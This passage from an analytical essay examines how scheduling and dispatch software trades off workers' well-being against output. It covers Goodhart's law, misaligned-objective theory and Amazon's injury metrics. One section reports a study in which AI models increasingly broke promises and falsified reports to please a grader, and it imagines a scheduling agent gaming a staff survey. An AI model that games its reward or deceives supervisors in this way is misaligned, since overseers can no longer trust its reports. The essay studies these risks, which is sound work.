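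The evidence suggests that the laws didn't cause large job losses, but it can't show that they cost employers nothing, because none of the nine evaluations has sales or profit as a main outcome. Compliance was also incomplete: two years after Seattle's law took effect, more than 40% of covered workers there still had less than two weeks' notice. Full compliance could cost employers more and help workers more.

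### Penalties as prices

Most of these rules make employers pay for schedule changes but don't forbid them, so scheduling software can treat them as another labour cost. In Seattle, an employer that moves a shift at short notice owes the worker an extra hour's pay, and one that cancels a shift owes half the lost wages. If a worker earns $20 an hour, moving a six-hour shift costs the employer $20. Cancelling it costs $60 in compensation but saves $120 in wages, so a system that maximises profit will still cancel the shift whenever the worker would bring in less than $60.

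Cancelling a shift saves the employer money as long as the price of doing so is below the full wage. This may be one reason why Schneider and colleagues found fewer changes in shift times but no significant drop in cancellations.

The laws also contain exceptions. *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?* (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025) explains that Seattle requires no extra pay when a worker responds to a message asking all staff to cover for an absent colleague. This lets employers cover absences cheaply, and the worker who fills in has at least chosen to. Chicago drops the extra pay for changes that don't reduce hours if both sides agree in writing beforehand, which offers less protection to workers afraid to refuse.

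### Sharing deliveries more equally

Delivery platforms face a different conflict, between couriers' earnings and customers' waiting times. In an invented example, two couriers share eight orders in an evening and earn €5 per order. One waits beside a row of restaurants and the other a few streets away. If the platform always sends the nearer courier, the first gets six orders and earns €30, while the second gets two and earns €10. The courier then takes an average of four minutes to reach the restaurant.

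To equalise the couriers' earnings, the platform has to move two orders to the second courier. If that courier takes three minutes longer to reach each one, the average rises by 45 seconds, to 4.75 minutes. If the second courier takes only 20 seconds longer, the average rises by five seconds. Equalising earnings over a month should therefore delay customers less than equalising them every evening, because the platform can wait for orders that either courier can reach in about the same time.

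A platform could run this calculation on thousands of past orders, but the result would be misleading if the simulated couriers never changed their behaviour. Once waiting near the restaurants no longer raised a courier's earnings, fewer couriers would do it, and waiting times would rise by more than the simulation predicted. On the other hand, couriers who now earn €10 might stay on the platform instead of quitting, which would shorten waiting times. Duckworth and colleagues' test with simulated analysts can't show such reactions either.

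### Which conflicts look real

Late shift changes caused by head office look like poor management, as do schedules that ignore the cost of losing experienced staff. A retailer that fixes its promotions two weeks ahead and sends accurate delivery figures can give staff steadier shifts without selling less. A scheduling optimiser can't correct the first problem if it treats the promotion calendar as fixed, or the second if it counts only wages.

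Workers' well-being and output do seem to conflict over the number of paid hours. If a care home's workload takes 400 hours a week, every extra hour it gives its staff is a cost, unless that hour improves the service or reduces turnover. Covering absences creates a similar conflict, because keeping a spare carer on each shift costs more in wages than calling people in on their days off. Somebody also has to work nights, because residents need care then.

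Giving workers two weeks' notice of their shifts conflicts with output to some extent. The conflict should be smaller in a care home than in a shop, since the home usually knows how many residents it will have next week. Most of the home's late rota changes probably come from staff absences, and steadier rotas might reduce those absences.

Economic growth alone won't settle these conflicts. The Economics Observatory reports that growth is only loosely associated with improvements in job prospects and working-time quality, and not at all with improvements in autonomy, work intensity, the social environment or physical conditions. It places more importance on how firms manage people and introduce technology.

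### A trial that could separate them

A chain of care homes could find out how much of its own conflict is real by assigning homes at random to one of four groups:

| | Usual staffing | Extra paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual rotas** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Steadier rotas** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If group 3 does better than group 1 for both staff and residents at no greater cost, the chain could have improved its usual rotas without hiring anyone. If only groups 2 and 4 do better, the benefit came from extra staffing, and someone has to decide whether it is worth the money. This comparison was not possible in Gap's experiment.

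The trial should include homes whose managers are unenthusiastic and run for at least a year to cover holidays, winter illness and some turnover. The chain would need to record wages, agency cover, recruitment and quality of care, along with each worker's hours, earnings and sleep. It should report results separately for men and women and for new and long-serving staff, because an average could hide a shift in hours like the one in Oregon. A delivery platform would have to randomise whole cities, since couriers in the same city compete for the same orders.

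A second stage could vary λ, for instance setting it at €0, €5, €10 and €20 a point in different homes. If well-being rises and total costs fall between €0 and €5, the conflict at that level was only apparent. Once further gains in well-being raise total costs, the conflict is real, and the trial measures how many euros each additional point costs. The staff and the owner could then bargain knowing that cost.

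## What happens to a measure of job quality once a system optimises it

A trial that varies λ measures well-being with a score. A chain of care homes that pays for each extra point will probably get a higher score, but its staff benefit only if the score still tracks their well-being once software chooses rotas to raise it. Economists call the risk that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target Goodhart's law. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who noted in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

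A survey compares rotas that managers drew up for all sorts of reasons. An optimiser searches through far more rotas, including some that no manager would think of, and keeps whichever scores highest. The score can then come apart from well-being in four ways:

- The system sacrifices goods that the score leaves out. If the score covers only hours and rest, the software may split up an experienced team to gain a point of either.
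- The link between the indicator and the good breaks. Long gaps between shifts go with good sleep in a home where most people work days. Software that maximises the gaps could give a carer 14 hours off between two night shifts, mostly in daylight, when many people sleep badly.
- People game the number. A manager who has to keep late changes down can record them as swaps that the carers asked for.
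- The data change because workers fear how the employer will use their answers. A carer who expects to lose shifts if she reports being tired will report that she feels fine.

An imperfect indicator can also overstate the quality of the chosen rotas without any gaming. Suppose each rota's score is its true value plus a random error, and the two are normally distributed with the same spread. A rota that scores 20 points above average then has an expected true value only 10 points above average. The more rotas the software searches, the larger the errors in the ones it picks.

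### Rewarding only what someone can measure

The classic model of this problem, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), describes a human worker who divides limited effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

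Suppose the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all. The best bonus per unit of effort on the measured task is then

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer, and k is the effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If an extra hour of test preparation is worth €10 and takes half an hour from creative work worth €12 an hour, the best bonus is €4. If the creative work is worth more than €20 an hour, any bonus does harm.

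The best bonus is always zero under stricter assumptions, namely that both tasks draw on the same attention, that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets none, and that the worker will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus then pulls all the attention to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, since the homeowner also wants care and courtesy.

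Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a care home a reason not to tie its manager's bonus to the well-being score, but it is less helpful for software. A manager on a fixed wage will still do things for her staff because she cares about them, while an optimiser does nothing for a good that is missing from its objective and constraints. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who write contracts, because both have to turn their goals into rules or rewards that capture only part of what they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers restrict what workers may do when they can't measure performance well, and a designer can restrict a scheduler in the same way.

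### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same problem for a machine. A person cares about several goods, the system's objective includes only some of them, and increasing any good uses up a shared resource. The system improves the objective as far as it can. If it settles on a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce that good further and use the freed resource to increase one that the objective includes.

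That minimum may be bearable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad, whatever optimisation method the system uses. First, pushing any good too far must make the outcome either impossible or undesirable, as typically happens when each extra unit of a good matters less than the last. Second, some good that the measure leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

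In a small example, a care home has ten units of slack, such as spare staff hours, to divide among rest, notice and learning from experienced colleagues. Each good's value to staff is the square root of the units it receives. The software's score counts rest and notice but not learning.

| Units of rest, notice, learning | Software's score | Value to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
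| 3.33 each | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

An equal split gives staff the most value, 5.48. From there, the software raises its score from 3.65 to 4.47, while the value to staff falls to 4.47, a loss of 18%. Staff at a home that started with 1, 1 and 8 would be better off at first, so an early evaluation could find that the score works well. If the software kept raising its score, they would end up worse off than at the start.

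The loss in the example is limited because learning can't fall below zero, but a bad back can harm a worker far more than ten spare hours could benefit her. The theorem also assumes that all the goods compete for the same resource. If a good uses almost none of that resource, such as fixing a promotion calendar two weeks ahead, the software can optimise the measure without sacrificing it, though optimising the measure doesn't ensure that the software provides it.

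### Pace targets and injuries at Amazon

The most detailed workplace evidence concerns Amazon's US warehouses. It comes largely from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon disputes the report. For jobs such as picking items from shelves, the report describes software that counts what each worker handles and automatically sends written warnings to the slowest 5%.

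In 2020, an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and found that injuries rose with the pace of work. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. This doesn't establish whether the warnings caused injuries, because a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a warning and report the injury later.

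A second internal team, Core AI, found the opposite pattern in 2022, with fewer injuries among faster workers, and suggested that slower workers were frailer. Its result has a similar weakness, because injured people work more slowly and the team acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time. It also had no data on how fast the company expected people to work.

Amazon calls the Soteria analysis flawed and points to a Washington State judge's 2024 ruling that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. It also reports that its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% from 2019 to 2023 while deliveries got faster. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, so the drop is weak evidence about how picking faster affects injuries.

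In a pilot at one Amazon warehouse in Washington from April to June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal injuries fell by half. Average picking speed fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but ended above 300. Three months at one site can't prove much, but the result suggests that a target for items per hour can harm workers' health, which it doesn't measure, and may not even maximise output for long. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, though the company says it uses some job rotation.

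### Injury counts as targets

An employer could respond by making the injury rate a target. Amazon did this in 2021, when it promised to halve its rate by 2025. US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid, among others, so the count depends partly on the medical care a company gives injured workers.

Amazon safety staff told the committee that they were under pressure to keep injured workers away from outside doctors, because a visit could make an injury recordable. A company slide from 2022 appears to recommend light duty only on the day of the injury, which can keep the injury from being recordable. At a Texas warehouse, regulators found that Amazon had listed only 7% of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 as recordable. Many of the others may have been minor cuts. Amazon denies hiding injuries and calls its recording failures clerical errors. Outsiders can't easily check,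 because the US safety regulator does not validate employers' injury counts, as NELP (2024), an American labour research group, points out.

Any gaming of the injury rate was limited, because Amazon stayed well short of its goal. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the union coalition Strategic Organizing Center, puts the company's 2024 rate more than 80% above the 2025 target. Amazon reports that its global rate has improved by 43% over six years.

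The size of an improvement also depends on the indicator used. Amazon's rate of injuries that led to time off fell by 75% from 2019 to 2023, compared with 28% for all recordable injuries. Part of the difference may come from giving injured people lighter work instead of sending them home. The Nation (2024) reports that Amazon had 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 employees, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry, though Amazon says competitors use different reporting codes. Light duty may be better for an injured worker than losing shifts, but an employer that tracked only time off would record an improvement in safety even if just as many people got hurt.

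### Orders that slow down before a bonus

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. One complaint was that platforms send fewer orders as a worker nears a bonus threshold, which workers believe is deliberate. Kumar and Narayanan did not measure this. Orders may slow because the lunch rush is ending, and couriers probably notice a wait more when a bonus depends on it.

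It could also happen without anybody intending it. Suppose a platform pays €5 per order and a €20 bonus for the twentieth order. One courier has completed 19 orders and is two minutes from the restaurant, and another has completed 12 and is five minutes away. If the software values each minute of delay at €1, sending the nearer courier costs €27 and sending the other costs €10. Software that minimises total cost will keep passing over the first courier. The platform would score well on an index of job quality that counted the size of the bonus on offer, even if few couriers ever got it.

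Couriers' records could show whether a system delays orders to those who are close to a bonus. If couriers pooled their data, as the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study proposed, they could compare waiting times for those one or two orders short of a bonus with waiting times for others in the same area at the same time who had just passed the threshold. Longer waits below the threshold would be strong evidence of a delay, whether or not the platform intended it. Weekly averages for each courier would hide the effect.

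Measures meant to protect workers can fail too. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that some platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. A driver can switch to a rival's app and keep driving, so the hours on one platform may look safe when the total is not. One worker said that a friend sometimes used his account, so the hours on it combine two people's work.

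### Answers that workers have reason to change

Content moderators, who review posts for violent or abusive material, need employers who notice when the work is harming them. *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, reports that employers may test these workers for resilience and screen them for mental health problems, and that low speed or accuracy can trigger warnings or removal. A moderator who thinks she could lose her job over a bad screening result has a good reason to hide her distress.

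The report's evidence on screening is one anonymous interview with an expert, and GIZ did not test whether moderators change their answers. The incentive to change them is clear enough, though. It is strongest for moderators who are struggling, whose answers matter most, since those who are coping well lose nothing by being honest.

Counting complaints has the same problem. One person told Kumar and Narayanan that platforms had deactivated the accounts of workers who had raised concerns or joined protests. Where workers fear this, the number of complaints can fall because conditions have got worse. A system that treated few complaints as a sign of a good job would then reward platforms for worse conditions.

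An employer can reduce workers' fear that their answers will affect their shifts by giving the raw answers to someone with no say over shifts, such as a union or an outside researcher, and seeing only averages for large groups. But the software then can't adjust a rota for one worker's tiredness, because it has no data on how tired each worker is.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Conventional rostering software only evaluates the formula it is given. A language model that builds rotas may also have learned during training to pay attention to how its work is graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what they think the grader rewards when the people they work for want something else.

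Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

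| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A similar gap appeared when the task was to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style and found that, as training went on, models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, company leaders or the law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training another model to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift in response to the grader's supposed style preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

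None of these tasks involved allocating work, and the growth varied even among the coding tasks. Released models also get safety training, which these versions lacked. Still, the results give employers a reason to be careful about training a scheduling agent on a well-being score. If the score comes from a weekly survey, an agent that can message staff might learn to send friendly reminders just before the survey and only to people who had a good week. If the score is easy to cheat, training on it may also make the agent more likely to cheat elsewhere.

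### Whether several measures resist better than one

Adding an indicator to an index helps most when it covers a good that the score would otherwise omit, and even a rough measure can help a lot. In the example with ten units of slack, if the software counts learning at half its true weight, it gives learning 1.1 units and the other two goods 4.4 each, for a total value to the staff of 5.27. That recovers about four-fifths of the value lost by leaving learning out.

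More indicators also give people more numbers to manipulate. In a weighted average, an employer can offset bad conditions by inflating whichever figure is easiest to change. An index based on the lowest score prevents this, but it gives employers the most reason to fake the lowest figure. Adding survey questions doesn't help if workers are afraid to answer honestly.

A floor limits how much an optimiser can reduce a measured good. If the home required two units of learning in every rota, the value to staff would stay at 5.41. But optimisation still favours trading away any amount above the floor.

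Soteria's later work shows how this could happen. Amazon's leaders rejected its early proposals and asked for ways to reduce injuries without slowing the work. The team then calculated the fastest picking rate that would leave injuries unchanged. This was 341 items an hour instead of 282, provided the warehouse was fully staffed and workers got more than seven times as much unpaid time off, among other changes. The time off would have made the job safer, but the higher target would have cancelled out that gain. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

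Floors also put pressure on whoever classifies each case, such as by deciding whether treatment counts as first aid or medical treatment, or whether a manager imposed a late change or a carer requested a swap.

A dashboard gives the software no total to maximise, so people choose instead, and they may notice things the figures miss. This works if the person choosing has no stake in any of the figures. A manager whose boss asks every month about the same two indicators will soon optimise those two. The employer can also publicise whichever figure improved, so readers should check which indicators it has dropped since last year.

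### Measures that the system never sees

One remedy is to track a measure of well-being that isn't given to the software and doesn't affect anyone's bonus. If the official score rises for six months and this measure doesn't, someone should find out why.

Fortune (2023) describes a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 sites, which found that 69% had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion caused by the job. Someone who stays at home without pay may never appear in an injury log, so the survey covers harm that the official injury rate can miss. However, people in pain may have been more willing to answer an online survey, and a single survey can't show a trend. A yearly survey of a random sample would give better warning of such harm.

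A held-back measure stops being an independent check if the employer uses it to choose between versions of the system. Suppose a chain of care homes tries twenty versions of its objective and keeps the one with the best survey results. The chain has then optimised for the survey, and some of the winning version's lead will be luck. If the system is a trained model, the developers also need to keep the measure out of the training data, because a model that has learned to produce whatever the grader scores highly may do well on any test it recognises.

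In a small workplace, such as a home with ten carers, one person's bad month can move the average by several points, and colleagues can often guess who gave which answer. Pooling results from several homes helps with both problems.

### Changing the objective and limiting the search

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the objective can prevent the damage. At each update, people choose the goods for which one more unit is currently worth the most relative to the resources it uses, and put those goods in the objective. If the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough between updates, every step makes people better off.

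In the table row with 4.5, 4.5 and 1 units, another unit of rest or notice would be worth about 0.22 to the staff, and another unit of learning about 0.41. The home should therefore add learning to the objective. It doesn't need exact weights, because it can ask staff what they most need more of. The proof assumes that people know how much they have of every good, including those that nobody has put into a formula. Staff who have worked the rota for a month will know this better than head office.

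There is no comparable evidence from workplaces. Replacing indicators regularly also has drawbacks. A new indicator has no history to compare it with, and managers who know which indicators come next can neglect the rest in the meantime. An employer could keep the held-back measure the same for years and change only the indicators that the software uses.

Another option in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to keep every unmentioned good at its current level. If a home starts with 1 unit of rest, 5 of notice and 4 of learning, the software can move two units from notice to rest without touching learning, which raises the value to staff from 5.24 to 5.46. Holding a good constant is hard when nobody measures it, but a limit on how many shifts may change from month to month is a rough substitute.

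Stopping early can also help. If the software moves from the equal split to 4.5, 4.5 and 1, it gets 72% of the possible gain in its score, while the staff suffer only 23% of the possible loss. Most of the harm comes from taking away the last unit. A home could accept the first rota that reaches an agreed score instead of searching for the highest.

Amazon provides some indirect evidence that easing the pressure to work fast reduces injuries. In March 2020 it paused its automatic warnings about speed, and total injuries in the early months of the pandemic fell 40% below their 2019 level. Soteria credited the pause with part of the fall. But Amazon also offered unlimited unpaid time off until May, and the pandemic changed much else about the work, so the size of that part is unknown. The company restarted the warnings in October, at first for the slowest 3% of workers.

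### Audits by workers

An auditor who reads only the injury log can't find an injury that isn't in it, but workers can because they know what happened to them. At least one Amazon worker asked for their warehouse's log and found their own injury missing. A member of the company's first-aid staff looked through the logs of nearby sites to see how his own could improve, and noticed that the sites had left out several injuries they should have recorded.

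Amazon objects that the Senate committee's staff spoke to only 135 of its more than 800,000 US workers. Those workers' accounts are a poor basis for estimating how common a problem is, especially since workers with grievances were more likely to come forward. The objection is weaker against accounts that documents support. A regular audit can avoid this bias by choosing shifts at random and asking the people who worked them.

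In a care home, two carers could sample 20 recorded swaps each month and ask the colleagues involved who had wanted the change. If five had been the manager's idea, the check would show that the home's figure for late changes was too low and roughly by how much. The carers would need paid time for this, access to the records and protection from retaliation.

Audits of this kind catch false records more easily than they catch aspects of job quality that the software leaves out. To find these omissions, the auditors can also ask which things the software doesn't measure have got worse since the last update, and use the answers to decide what to include in the next version.
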